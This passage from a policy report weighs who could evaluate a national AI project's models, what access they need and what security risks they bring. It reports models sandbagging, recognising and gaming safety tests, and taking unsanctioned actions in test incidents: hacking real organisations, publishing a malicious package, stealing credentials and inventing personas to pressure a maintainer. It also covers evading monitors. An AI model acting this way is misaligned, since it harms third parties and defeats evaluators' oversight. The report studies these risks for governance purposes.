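- the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit in Virginia
- Lincoln Laboratory, which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology runs near Boston
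- the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), which Carnegie Mellon University runs in Pittsburgh

All four have done AI and cybersecurity projects and have worked with the agencies that the order puts in charge of testing. They also have technical staff, secure facilities and existing contracts with the Department of War. Nearly all of the Energy Department's national laboratories are also FFRDCs.

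Their strongest public record is in security. SEI has coordinated the handling of newly found software flaws since 1988, and MITRE maintains a widely used catalogue of the techniques that hackers use. Such centres could attack a project's networks to find weak points, or run hacking tests with classified questions. They could also bring in specialists from other organisations and give them a secure place to work. But there is no public evidence that they can catch a frontier model deceiving its testers. This may be partly because the centres are limited in the outside work they can do, whereas METR and Apollo gained much of their practice by working with AI companies.

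The Federation of American Scientists argues that these limits make FFRDCs independent, because they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. That is a good argument while companies build the models, but if the Department of War ran a national project, the four centres would be judging the work of a department that supplies much of their income. A laboratory with a different sponsor, such as the Department of Energy, would be somewhat more independent.

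### Skill against clearance

The table shows who could do each job. The middle column lists organisations that have done the work on frontier models. The right-hand column is a judgement based on each institution's general field, because much of what cleared institutions do is secret.

| Job | Experience with frontier models | Cleared institutions with related skills |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking ability | AISI, CAISI, Irregular | NSA, MITRE, Lincoln Laboratory, SEI |
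| Biological and chemical ability | SecureBio, Scale, AISI | National laboratories |
| Autonomous AI research | METR | Few, if any |
| Deception and misalignment | Apollo, METR, Transluce, AISI | Few, if any |
| Red-teaming of safeguards | Gray Swan, FAR.AI, AISI | MITRE, SEI |
| Control research | Redwood, METR, AISI | Few, if any |
| Audit of safety and security practices | METR, for parts of a company's practice | MITRE and IDA, mainly for security |
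| Information security | Commercial security firms | NSA, MITRE, Lincoln Laboratory, SEI |

The specialists are limited mainly by staff numbers. METR had 35 staff in August 2026 and was offering salaries of up to $503,000 a year. Barnes told Business Insider that it still couldn't find enough people, according to *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial site 金融界. Money was much less of a problem, as METR had secured commitments of about $71 million in six months.

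As a rough guide, if each of the six jobs took six people, the size of Apollo's team at OpenAI, together they would need 36, one more than METR's entire staff. The companies already compete for the same experts. Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* quotes a statement that METR and other independent groups feel "woefully under-resourced" and are struggling to build benchmarks fast enough, answer developers' safety claims and run all the assessments that companies and governments request.

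These organisations were not built around secret work either. In a job advertisement, METR (2026) offers to sponsor visas for foreign staff, who usually cannot get an American clearance. In 2024 it shared a Berkeley coworking space with other AI safety groups, according to its *Head of People* advertisement. METR does take confidentiality seriously. METR (2026) describes six levels of sensitivity, with codenames for work on unreleased models and access only for the researchers directly involved. Attackers nevertheless stole one of its access keys in March 2026, though the key was for public models and METR (2026) believes they reached nothing sensitive.

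Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) likewise describes strict internal limits on who sees what, and says the organisation was still working towards two commercial security certifications. These precautions are reasonable for a small organisation handling company secrets, but a project worried about foreign intelligence services would want much more.

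Curi reports that some people in the White House and the AI companies also doubt the independence of the existing testing groups, seeing them as too close to the leading developers, and that critics have singled out people at METR for ties to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk. One lead outside investigator of a security incident involving OpenAI and the company Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR said he joined after the investigation ended. Such ties are hard to avoid in a small field, so disclosure and recusal matter more than finding experts with no connections.

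The organisations also differ in how they handle financial ties to AI companies. METR takes no funding from them, though it uses large amounts of free access to their models. Apollo asks clients to pay the market rate but refuses fees that depend on the result. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, rules out evaluators that frontier companies own or govern, as well as payment that depends on findings. Both policies seem compatible with these conditions. Scale would have more trouble meeting them because Meta bought a 49 percent stake in it in 2025, which would matter a great deal if Meta were one of the project's contractors.

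FFRDCs look like the better choice for hacking tests and information security, where their general experience applies and the work involves the most sensitive systems. For deception, control and autonomous research, the specialists' greater skill seems to matter more than their lack of clearances. A government can clear some of them and lend them secure rooms, but it can't quickly give a cleared engineer several years of practice with frontier models. FFRDC staff and specialists could work in joint teams, with an FFRDC as host. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar structure for audits, with a lead auditor who takes responsibility and hires subcontractors for fields such as security and biosafety.

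The specialists could lose their advantage, though. Krywko notes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are already changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Specialists keep up by testing each new model from several companies. If a centralised project became the only frontier developer and shut them out for two years, it could not count on their skills still being current when it needed them again.

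### Where few or no bodies qualify

The largest gap is in auditing. Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field in December 2025 and found that outside assessors concentrated on models and rarely examined safety culture or how a company managed risk. The assessments that began in late 2026 go further. Apollo's four-month assessment at OpenAI comes close to AAL-2 in length and access, but it covers a few claims about misaligned behaviour and not the company as a whole. Anthropic also lists the consulting company Accenture as an evaluator. A full audit would need both the knowledge of how to examine a large organisation, which firms like Accenture have, and METR's knowledge of how models behave.

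It is harder to prove that the project has no secret models. Auditors would have to account for its computing power so that a large training run could not go unnoticed. According to the paper, this would probably require records that nobody can alter without detection. Such methods are still being researched. Until they work, an outside auditor could report on the models that officials chose to show, but could not rule out the existence of others.

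Plenty of qualified testers can assess a network's security against spies and criminals. Far fewer know how to test it against a capable model that is already inside, with permission to write code and run experiments. An FFRDC would understand the network and Redwood or METR would understand the model, so this job probably needs a joint team from the start.

Control researchers with security clearances may be the scarcest of all. The few groups that do this work have little reason to seek clearances while companies own the frontier models, and the government has little reason to sponsor them. If a project began suddenly and immediately classified its monitoring systems, almost nobody outside it might have both the skill and the permission to test them.

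## How much access do outside evaluators need?

Until recently, most outside evaluators of a new frontier model had a few days to ask it questions and read the answers. That can be enough to show that a model is dangerous, but rarely that it is safe. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. More of one doesn't make up for a lack of another. A full account of the training data may not help an evaluator find a hidden trigger in the finished model, and a team with only a week will hardly have time to read the account.

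### What each kind of access can answer

An evaluator who can only put questions to a model has black-box access. This can show that the model has a skill, such as when it breaks into a practice network, and how easily people can talk it out of its refusals. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the skill, its safeguards may have stopped it, or the evaluator may have asked in the wrong way or allowed too few attempts. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) mentions hacking tests in which developers count a success if any of twelve attempts works. A model that succeeds once in ten tries would pass such a test about 72 percent of the time if the attempts are independent, but an outsider limited to one attempt would usually see it fail.

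Frontier models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, but users often see only a summary. The full text, called the chain of thought, can show whether a model that failed a task tried and got stuck, or could have done it and chose not to. It is weaker evidence than it used to be. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at AISI report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

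Developers can let evaluators test how a model behaves when it doesn't refuse by providing a "helpful-only" version, which was never trained to refuse. They can also switch off the classifiers, separate programs that screen prompts and answers. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 had its cyber safeguards disabled in the AISI tests that went wrong, and it took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. A version that refused hacking tasks would probably not have got far enough to show this behaviour.

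Retraining, or fine-tuning, means training the model further on examples the evaluator chooses. It can bring out abilities that no prompt did, and it shows what a thief could do with a stolen copy. Charnock and colleagues class it as grey-box access, along with log-probabilities, which record how likely the model was to produce each word or part of a word. Log-probabilities help evaluators study rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who asks 1,000 times has about a 90 percent chance of never seeing it. With log-probabilities, the evaluator could calculate the chance of that exact answer from a single run, but only if they knew which answer to look for.

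White-box access lets evaluators read a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a prompt) and its gradients (which show how small changes inside the model would change its output). They can then look for signs that the model is asserting something it treats as false, or that it has recognised a test without saying so in its output. They can also alter the activations to see whether a hidden ability appears. Charnock and colleagues report that, on models with public weights, these methods have uncovered harmful behaviour that questioning missed entirely. As of January 2026, outside evaluators had not tried them on a closed model.

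Documents help evaluators decide what to test and how to interpret the results. A breakdown of the training data shows which dangerous subjects the data covers. Evaluators can use the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before any user's request) and a list of the model's tools to judge whether a test resembles the way people use the model. Records of the developer's own tests show whether anyone has already seen the behaviour the evaluators are looking for. Developers sometimes offer an assurance instead of records. OpenAI once told METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results, which was useful to know but impossible for an outsider to check.

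### Three access levels and the EU's standard

Charnock and colleagues combine these kinds of access into three levels, AL1 to AL3, each of which includes everything in the level below. (They are separate from the AI Assurance Levels for audits.)

| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What they learn about it | Matching standard in the EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Question it with classifiers on or off; read its full reasoning; use helpful-only versions and versions saved during training | Sensitive topics in the training data; system prompt and tools; the developer's statements about its own tests; how the safeguards work | "Best practice" |
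| AL2 | Retrain it on chosen data; see log-probabilities and classifier responses; change how it selects words | How the developer ran its own tests; the settings and data connections in use | "The state of the art" |
| AL3 | Read and alter its internals; retrain it towards a goal of their choosing; inspect the classifiers directly | Full test reports and transcripts; detailed contents of the training data; rules on which staff can use the model | "More innovative" methods |

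AL1 and AL2 both come with at least 20 business days, and AL3 with more.

The right-hand column refers to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which sets out how developers can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The Code is voluntary, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that regulators will assume a developer who follows it complies with the Act. Developers who sign it must have independent evaluators test their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already judged safe or they have searched and found nobody qualified. They must give those evaluators adequate access, information, time and computing power, and may not store or analyse the evaluators' questions and the model's answers without permission.

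The Code does not specify what access is adequate for each test. Charnock and colleagues read AL1 as its minimum, though they acknowledge that the Code is open to interpretation. Their reading may be too generous to developers. The Code lists activations and gradients among the things evaluators should get "as appropriate". It also requires state-of-the-art methods for drawing out a model's abilities, and gives fine-tuning as an example. AL1 does not include activations, gradients or fine-tuning.

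Developers have often provided less access than even AL1 calls for. Outside evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and one with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Charnock and colleagues found no developer that had given anyone more than 20 business days. Some companies allowed more time later in 2026. Apollo's assessment at OpenAI, for example, lasted four months. Executive Order 14409 gives US officials at most 30 days, or about 21 working days, which is close to the minimum suitable for most tests under the Code.

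### Why thin access misses dangerous skills

A false negative is a test that finds no dangerous ability in a model that has one. Charnock and colleagues argue that limited access makes this error more likely for several reasons. A few thousand questions cover almost none of the possible prompts, and the result depends heavily on the evaluator's skill at writing them. A team with only one to three weeks usually has to reuse existing tests, with no time to build tools suited to the new model or to repeat runs that failed because of a software bug. If the developer keeps its own results secret, the outsiders may spend their time on areas it has already covered and miss areas it neglected.

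Limited access weakens findings of safety more than findings of danger. An evaluator with one day and a chat window can prove that a model can hack a server by getting it to do so, but showing that no reasonable effort would succeed takes far longer. More access can also reduce false positives, because evaluators can rerun a surprising result.

The paper reviews existing research and reports no new experiments, and much of the evidence on white-box methods comes from open models. It gives good reasons to expect that deeper access would reduce false negatives, but doesn't estimate by how much.

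### One hidden skill at each level

Suppose a national project has trained a model that can find unknown flaws in the software that runs power stations and write working attacks on them. The outside evaluators do not know this, and have 50 practice systems for it to attack. The scores below are made up to show how the evaluators' conclusions would change with their level of access.

The ordinary version of the model refuses nearly every task. The evaluators can conclude that its safeguards work against their prompts, but they learn almost nothing about how well it could do the tasks.

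At AL1, the evaluators switch off the safeguards. The model now attempts every task and completes three. If the evaluators read its reasoning and see it try sensible approaches and run out of ideas, they could reasonably report that it has little skill with the tools they gave it. If it remarks that a high score might lead to tighter restrictions, they would suspect it of underperforming on purpose, but they couldn't say how capable it was. The model might also be underperforming on purpose even if its reasoning looks like an honest attempt.

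At AL2, the evaluators retrain the model on a few dozen similar solved tasks, and its score on new systems rises from 3 to 35. So little training is unlikely to have taught it a whole field of hacking, so the evaluators would report that the model probably already had the skill. They might have reached this conclusion sooner from the project's notes on its own tests, for instance if staff had recorded much better results with different tools. If the score had stayed at 3, the evaluators could be more confident that the model lacked the skill, though they might have chosen the wrong training examples.

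The evaluators still couldn't explain why the model failed at first. It may have needed better prompts, or it may have been hiding the skill. This matters because if a model hides one skill, all its other results are in doubt.

At AL3 the evaluators could build a probe, a small program that reads the model's activations, using cases where they had told the model to fail deliberately. If the same pattern appeared in the original 47 failures, and the score rose when they suppressed it, they would have good evidence that the model was hiding its skill. The project's full test transcripts might show it doing the same thing elsewhere. If they found no such signs and retraining made no difference, they could be more confident than at any other level that the model lacked the skill. This would still not be proof, because a probe can miss deception unlike the examples used to build it.

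Poor prompting is a common problem, but there is less evidence that models hide skills of their own accord. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of AISI research, reports that models could strategically underperform when prompted to, but that AISI had no evidence of them attempting it spontaneously as of January 2026. Developers have released much stronger models since. AISI has also compared ten methods of detecting such underperformance.

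### Models that suspect a test

A model that behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested can distort the results, even if it hides no skill. UK AISI published its latest findings on this in December 2026, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. In 96 percent of runs in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). This doesn't mean that the model was sure it was being evaluated, or that it acted differently, in all of those runs.

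Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2 came closer to measuring the effect of test awareness. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internals reviewed each transcript, and a judge then scored whether signs of test awareness were connected to something the model did. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that the scores indicated a connection in 43 percent of transcripts, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 32 percent for Opus 5. But cheema complains that Anthropic says little or nothing about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

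A small experiment by another LessWrong writer suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put models in an environment that tempts them to cheat. Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57 to 53 percent. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

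Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI found in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* that all six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference to its performance, but telling it what the test measured made a large difference, and correct and incorrect descriptions had opposite effects. This may explain peralice's result, since the added line hinted at the benchmark's purpose. The findings also mean that evaluators can't assume a model that suspects it is being tested always looks safer than it is.

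Test awareness can also inflate measures of ability. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where the model recognised a web-search test and decrypted the test's answers.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, advise evaluators against excusing bad behaviour because the model thought nothing was real. When they recreated AISI's incident in simulation, Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. An evaluator who took its reasoning at face value would have judged the model too leniently.

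These findings strengthen the case for giving evaluators access to a model's full reasoning and its internals. The reasoning shows when the model mentions a test, and the internals may contain signs that it has identified a possible test without mentioning it. Evaluators also need records of what the model does in ordinary use, which none of the three access levels includes. Hsu and Arnesen could find a gap between testing and real use because they had data on both. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during training and internal use among the company's main sources of evidence, and an outsider who can only question the model sees none of it. If those records are too sensitive to share, a developer could at least give evaluators its real system prompts, tools and typical tasks so they can build tests that look like ordinary work.

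Outsiders can study some of the problem of test awareness, where models recognize that they are being tested, on open models, whose internals they can already access in full. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the level of American models in a few months.

### When limited access is enough

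There is a good case that most tests need only limited access. Deeper access takes up the developer's staff time and makes leaks more likely, and it adds little when evaluators could answer the question with a few prompts. Charnock and colleagues themselves consider AL1 suitable for minor updates and low-risk models.

Limited access to a model is enough for some evaluations, most clearly red-teaming. Someone trying to trick a model through its normal interface has only prompts to work with, so a red team with the same access can test that threat realistically. Limited access is also enough to check that an update hasn't weakened safeguards, to compare models on a standard test such as DualChem, or to study how much a model helps a novice. Audits and control research need plenty of information but often little access to the model's internals. An auditor mainly needs logs and other records,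 and a control researcher needs the monitoring system and examples of what it missed.

A more ambitious version of the argument covers deception. The Google DeepMind paper *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness* proposes testing whether a model can understand its own situation and work out how to get around oversight, two abilities it would need to scheme successfully. A model that fails these tests very likely couldn't scheme successfully in use, so there would be less need to search its internals for hidden aims. The paper made this case for the Gemini models of its time.

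This argument holds only while models are weak in at least one of the two abilities and not yet able to fail the tests on purpose. A model that considers in 96 percent of runs whether it is being tested already seems to have much of the first ability. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) still argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. But it lists among its limitations that those capabilities may be stronger, and evaluation awareness more common, than the company believes.

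Evaluators with limited access can look for faults and study what ordinary users could do with a model. But their findings are a poor basis for giving the model more freedom on the grounds that it lacks a dangerous skill or isn't deceiving anyone.

### What changes when the government is the developer

Evaluators have to negotiate with a company for access, and the company weighs each request against its trade secrets. A national project could grant AL3 with a single order, but it would still need staff to supervise visitors. Charnock and colleagues name security and limited staff time as the two main obstacles to wider access. Outside evaluators also have little practice using white-box methods on closed frontier models, so their first attempts would probably be slow.

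The timing of tests would change too. The EU Code requires a full assessment before a model goes on the market and allows lighter tests during development. A project that kept its models for internal use would never reach that deadline, so it would need the full assessment before staff first used a model. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks are now emerging during development. The institute has started to prepare for this with tests that simulate models at work inside an AI company, described in *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*. Anthropic also has a review process before internal deployment.

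Charnock and colleagues suggest AL3 for cases where a decision to deploy depends on the result, and the first internal use of a much more capable model would be such a decision. But AL3 takes more than 20 business days, and a model still in training can change a lot in that time. Evaluators who came in for each test would often assess an old version. It would be better to give a small team standing access to the versions saved during training, so it could build its tools on them and repeat the most important tests on the final version. Project staff would still want to start using the finished model before the evaluators were done. The project would then have to make staff wait, or let them use it with fewer permissions and close monitoring.

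## What security risks do outside evaluators bring?

An outside team with access to a national project's unreleased models would interest foreign intelligence services. A careless or dishonest member could leak secrets, or a spy could break into the team's computers. The damage would depend on what the team could access, and much of what the project would most want to protect never has to leave the project's own machines.

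### What could be lost

Model weights are the most valuable thing to steal. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model then appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) use the case as an example of accidental exposure in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report for the British defence think tank RUSI. Researchers who instead test a model on the developer's computers do not hold a copy of the weights that could leak.

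Algorithmic secrets are harder to contain. The RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that these secrets are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. They can also be very valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival who learned two years of unpublished methods would need only about an eighth as much computing.

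Tests also produce dangerous material, such as working attack code or advice on making a weapon, and they reveal weaknesses in the safeguards. Criminals and spies would want to know about these weaknesses. Control researchers write down how a model could get past its monitors, and a misaligned model that found those notes could use them to evade monitoring.

An evaluator could also reveal that a breakthrough has happened, or when. A rival government that heard of a much stronger model might speed up its own programme or try harder to steal the weights. METR warns its staff about calendar entries that appear on meeting-room displays and about betting on public prediction markets. Even confirming that METR does not have access to a model can reveal something. A team with standing access would reveal less than one called in suddenly, because its visits would be routine.

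The table uses the three access levels from the previous section.

| What could be lost | Exposed at AL1 | Added at AL2 | Added at AL3 | Must it leave the project? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A rough imitation, trained on many of the model's answers | A closer imitation, using log-probabilities | The weights themselves, if evaluators can copy files | No |
| Algorithmic secrets | Hints in the model's reasoning and system prompt | Settings and details of the project's own tests | Training data and parts of the model's design | No, except what evaluators remember |
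| Dangerous outputs | Most of them, once the safeguards are off | Abilities that retraining brings out | Little more | No, except what evaluators remember |
| Weaknesses in safeguards | Prompts that get past them | How the classifiers respond | How the classifiers work inside | No, except what evaluators remember |
| Fact or timing of a breakthrough | Nearly everything | Little more | Little more | Yes, once evaluators know of the model |

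Keeping evaluators at AL1 therefore protects the weights and most of the secrets, but does much less to reduce the other risks. A red-teamer who can only prompt the model can still learn how to defeat its safeguards, because the job is to look for ways to do so.

### RUSI's matrix of access and risk

Hurel and colleagues drew on three workshops in late 2025 and on consultations, involving 39 experts in all. They identify seven categories of threat:

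- model theft, either by copying the weights or by training an imitation on the model's answers, which is called distillation
- capability reconstruction, where someone learns enough about the training to build a similar model
- model manipulation, such as planting a hidden trigger in the weights
- jailbreaks and other ways around the safeguards
- accidental exposure
- credential compromise, where an attacker obtains an evaluator's login
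- access persistence, where an account stays open after the work has finished and someone exploits it

They treat weaponisation, the use of a model to cause real harm, as a possible outcome of the others.

The matrix sets these threats against eight kinds of access, from asking questions to using the computers that run the model. A cell is rated high if the attack would be much harder without that kind of access, medium if the access helps but is not the main means of attack, and low if it contributes indirectly. The ratings are based on published research, reported incidents and the experts' opinions, and the report calls them indicative.

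In the table, asking questions has a medium rating for model theft because someone could use an evaluator's account to collect enough answers to train an imitation, though not an exact copy. Reading the weights has a high rating for theft because the thief could take the model itself. Changing the model's internals has a high rating for manipulation because a hidden trigger would stay in the model and affect everyone who used it later. Evaluation results have a high rating for accidental exposure because a misplaced file could reveal both what the model can do and how the evaluators tested it.

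Every kind of access in the matrix carries some risk. Write access, the power to change the model, carries the most, while questions and evaluation results carry the least. Stolen logins and forgotten accounts make every other threat worse, so the report recommends controls such as credentials that expire automatically. Training data mostly helps someone who wants to rebuild the model, and evaluation data helps someone who wants to get past its safeguards.

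The finding on write access is a problem for evaluators because retraining, one of the best ways to uncover a hidden skill, counts as write access. But the danger is mainly to whoever uses the altered model afterwards. If evaluators retrain a separate copy and the project then deletes it, a hidden trigger would have little chance to do harm.

The matrix is a useful checklist but a poor guide to how likely a leak is. Its ratings depend on the kind of access and not on who has it, so a careless start-up and a guarded national laboratory would get the same scores. Many of its real examples do not involve evaluators, and it leaves out government evaluators. Google supported the project and has a stake in how much access outsiders get. That support does not seem to have biased the report against outsiders, as it argues for making outside evaluation easier.

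### What attackers have taken from evaluators

In April 2026, unauthorized users apparently reached a restricted model through an evaluator. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that members of a private online forum gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. One member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group used this person's credentials and details from a data breach at Mercor, an AI training start-up, to work out where the model was. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no sign of activity beyond the contractor's systems. Bloomberg's source said the group could also reach other unreleased models.

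The group used the model, but there is no report that it obtained the weights. Evaluators were also not the only security risk. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes a security executive who thought a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at about 40 partner companies probably had access. Fortune had first learned of the model from a publicly accessible database.

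METR has published a much fuller account of its own two incidents. In March 2026 one of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal cloud server behind a Google login. The researcher had used AI to write the app, and a bug in it silently switched off the login, leaving the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker found the server and got an API key, which lets a program use a company's models, by asking one of the agents for it. Over three weeks the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits on public models.

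METR was slow to notice for reasons that would apply to many evaluators. Its tests normally use models very heavily and produce many spurious errors. The developer had also given it free credits, so there was no bill to cause alarm and no spending limit on the key. The researcher had no access to sensitive models. But someone who stole a key to a secret model could collect answers for distillation in the same way, and the traffic might look like an ordinary evaluation.

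In early May someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and perhaps to get access to frontier models. The attackers used AI agents to look for weaknesses, tried stolen passwords and sent staff phishing messages. During the same period, a bug made it possible to query an internal METR database through its public website. The database was supposed to hold only results from non-sensitive models, but it also contained some outputs from sensitive ones. METR took the service offline in its first response to the attack, then restored it a few days later without noticing the bug. An independent security researcher later found the bug and reported it for a reward.

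METR believes nobody took sensitive information in either incident. Its security consultant, Calif, checked the March findings and made its own assessment. In May the attackers probed the faulty service only in passing. To get the sensitive outputs, they would have had to discover the bug, find the right files and download them without causing an error. METR's conclusion seems reasonable, though it depends mostly on METR's own records and its reading of them.

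METR sorts its data into four classes:

1. published material
2. unpublished results from public models, and keys to those models
3. outputs from private models or hidden reasoning, and keys to private models or models without safeguards
4. highly sensitive information, such as a model's architecture, training process or release date, or a company's internal incidents

The stolen key was in class 2 and the misplaced outputs were in class 3. METR knows of no exposure of class 4, which covers algorithmic secrets and the timing of new models.

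Afterwards METR hired a security lead and paid Calif for more testing. It now keeps its public services separate from its internal systems and reviews researchers' apps before they go online. It has also tightened its rules on using METR credentials on personal machines, made credentials expire sooner, and added alerts for unusual use of keys. These are sensible fixes, but most are standard practice that a national project would expect before it gave any outsider access.

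### When the model causes the breach

Hurel and colleagues focus on human attackers and human mistakes, and mostly leave aside models that misbehave during a test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes such cases, found in a search of 141,006 test runs. In six runs, Claude models had reached the internet from, or while interacting with, an environment belonging to the testing firm Irregular, and had broken into three real organisations. Claude had been told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about whether this was true.

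In one run, Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. The model stole credentials from a security company that it had not known existed. Neither of the two victims that Anthropic reached had noticed anything.

OpenAI and Meta also traced incidents to Irregular's test environment. Irregular declined to say whether the problem had affected other clients, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. The Next Web (2026) describes this as a single point of failure. A partnership of several companies could have the same weakness if they all hired one testing firm.

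Government evaluators make such mistakes too. In the AISI tests that went wrong in July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of 122 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. In the worst case, an agent invented people online and used them to press the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused. The behaviour began on 25 July, but AISI discovered it only on 28 July, when its general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic. AISI then contained the incident within about an hour.

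When an outside firm helps test a national project's model, each organisation may assume the other has cut the internet connection, and the model could then break into a foreign company. The victim's government might take this for a deliberate attack by a state, and the break-in could also reveal that the model existed and how capable it was. Project staff could cause the same accident on their own, as OpenAI did when its models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face.

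### Could a small nonprofit keep out a state?

The specialist evaluators already take more care than their size might suggest. Besides its six levels of confidentiality, METR makes a secret copy of its code for each evaluation of an unreleased model. Its staff can log in only with a phishing-resistant method. New employees practise handling awkward questions in mock conversations, and METR keeps a log of slips and near misses. Apollo Research gives every new project its highest level of secrecy, and anyone who wants to lower it must justify the change.

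METR also has a SOC 2 report, which companies commonly use to show customers that an outside auditor has examined their security. METR's *System and Organization Controls Report* is Type 1, meaning the auditor judged whether METR had designed its controls suitably as of 1 August 2025 but did not test whether they worked over time. The report covers METR's main evaluation platform and excludes developers' sandboxes and non-production accounts. The March theft, seven months later, began on a researcher's personal server, which an audit of the main platform would not have examined.

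In RAND's work on algorithmic secrets, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five security levels, each matched to a more capable attacker than the last. The first two are basic good practice. Level 3 adds measures such as insider-threat programmes and divided networks, and offers meaningful protection against insiders and organised criminals. The work suggests that keeping out a state would take Levels 4 and 5, which call for isolated buildings shielded against electronic eavesdropping, vetting to government standards, and limits on researchers' travel and communications. Some of these measures may be impossible without government help.

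METR's published controls look like level 2 with parts of level 3. That is respectable for such a small organisation, but a capable intelligence service that made a serious effort would probably get in. Even the large AI companies might struggle to stop one. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compare four ways of improving the companies' security and rate only government-enforced standards as a defence against nation-states. A task force of more than 50 participants is still working out a standard for the highest level of AI security, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

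METR is also a more tempting target than most organisations of its size. For its Frontier Risk Report, it had access to four leading developers' models and to unpublished information about how the developers used them. Few people inside any one of these companies could see as much of the other three. In a partnership between several developers, targeting an evaluator who visited all of them could become the easiest way to learn how far each had got.

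More money would help, and METR now has plenty, but evaluators cannot buy a government background investigation or a warning based on classified intelligence. Mitch and colleagues suggest giving AI developers more access to government vetting and to government hackers who test their defences. A national project could give its evaluators the same access. The safer assumption would still be that a hostile state can read whatever an evaluator keeps in its own office.

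### The risk from the project's own staff

Outsiders would be a small fraction of the people who could leak. As an illustration, suppose 5,000 insiders have access to sensitive material and the project admits 36 outsiders, enough for six teams of six. If everyone is equally likely to leak, the outsiders raise the expected number of leaks by 0.7 percent. To raise it by 10 percent, each outsider would have to be about 14 times as likely to leak as an insider. In a project with only 500 insiders, 36 equally leak-prone outsiders would add about 7 percent. This comparison assumes that all leaks are equally harmful.

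Insiders can usually do more damage than outside evaluators. They write the training code, know which ideas worked, and stay for years. In 2025 US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with economic espionage over secrets about the company's AI supercomputing centres. Participants in RAND's study rated human spying and weaknesses in personnel and procedures as highly feasible routes to algorithmic secrets, even for the least capable attackers. Vetting reduces the risk from both insiders and outside evaluators, although spies passed it in the Manhattan Project.

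An outside evaluator might be riskier than an average member of staff, because evaluators often work for several developers and many build their careers on publishing. Some also learn of many of the project's weaknesses, while an engineer might know of only one. But evaluators can be given narrower access than engineers, for shorter periods and under closer supervision. They may also reduce the total risk by finding weaknesses before a spy or a model does. METR and Redwood, for example, found several previously unknown weaknesses in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their AI agents.

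A nonprofit that stores a project's test results gives spies a second network to attack, whether it employs six people or 600. METR's misplaced data in May came from a store of this kind. So admitting a few dozen vetted evaluators to the project's own buildings seems to add little risk compared with the risk from its staff, but sending model outputs, keys or internal documents to the evaluators' offices would be much harder to justify.

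## How could outsiders be cleared to see classified work?

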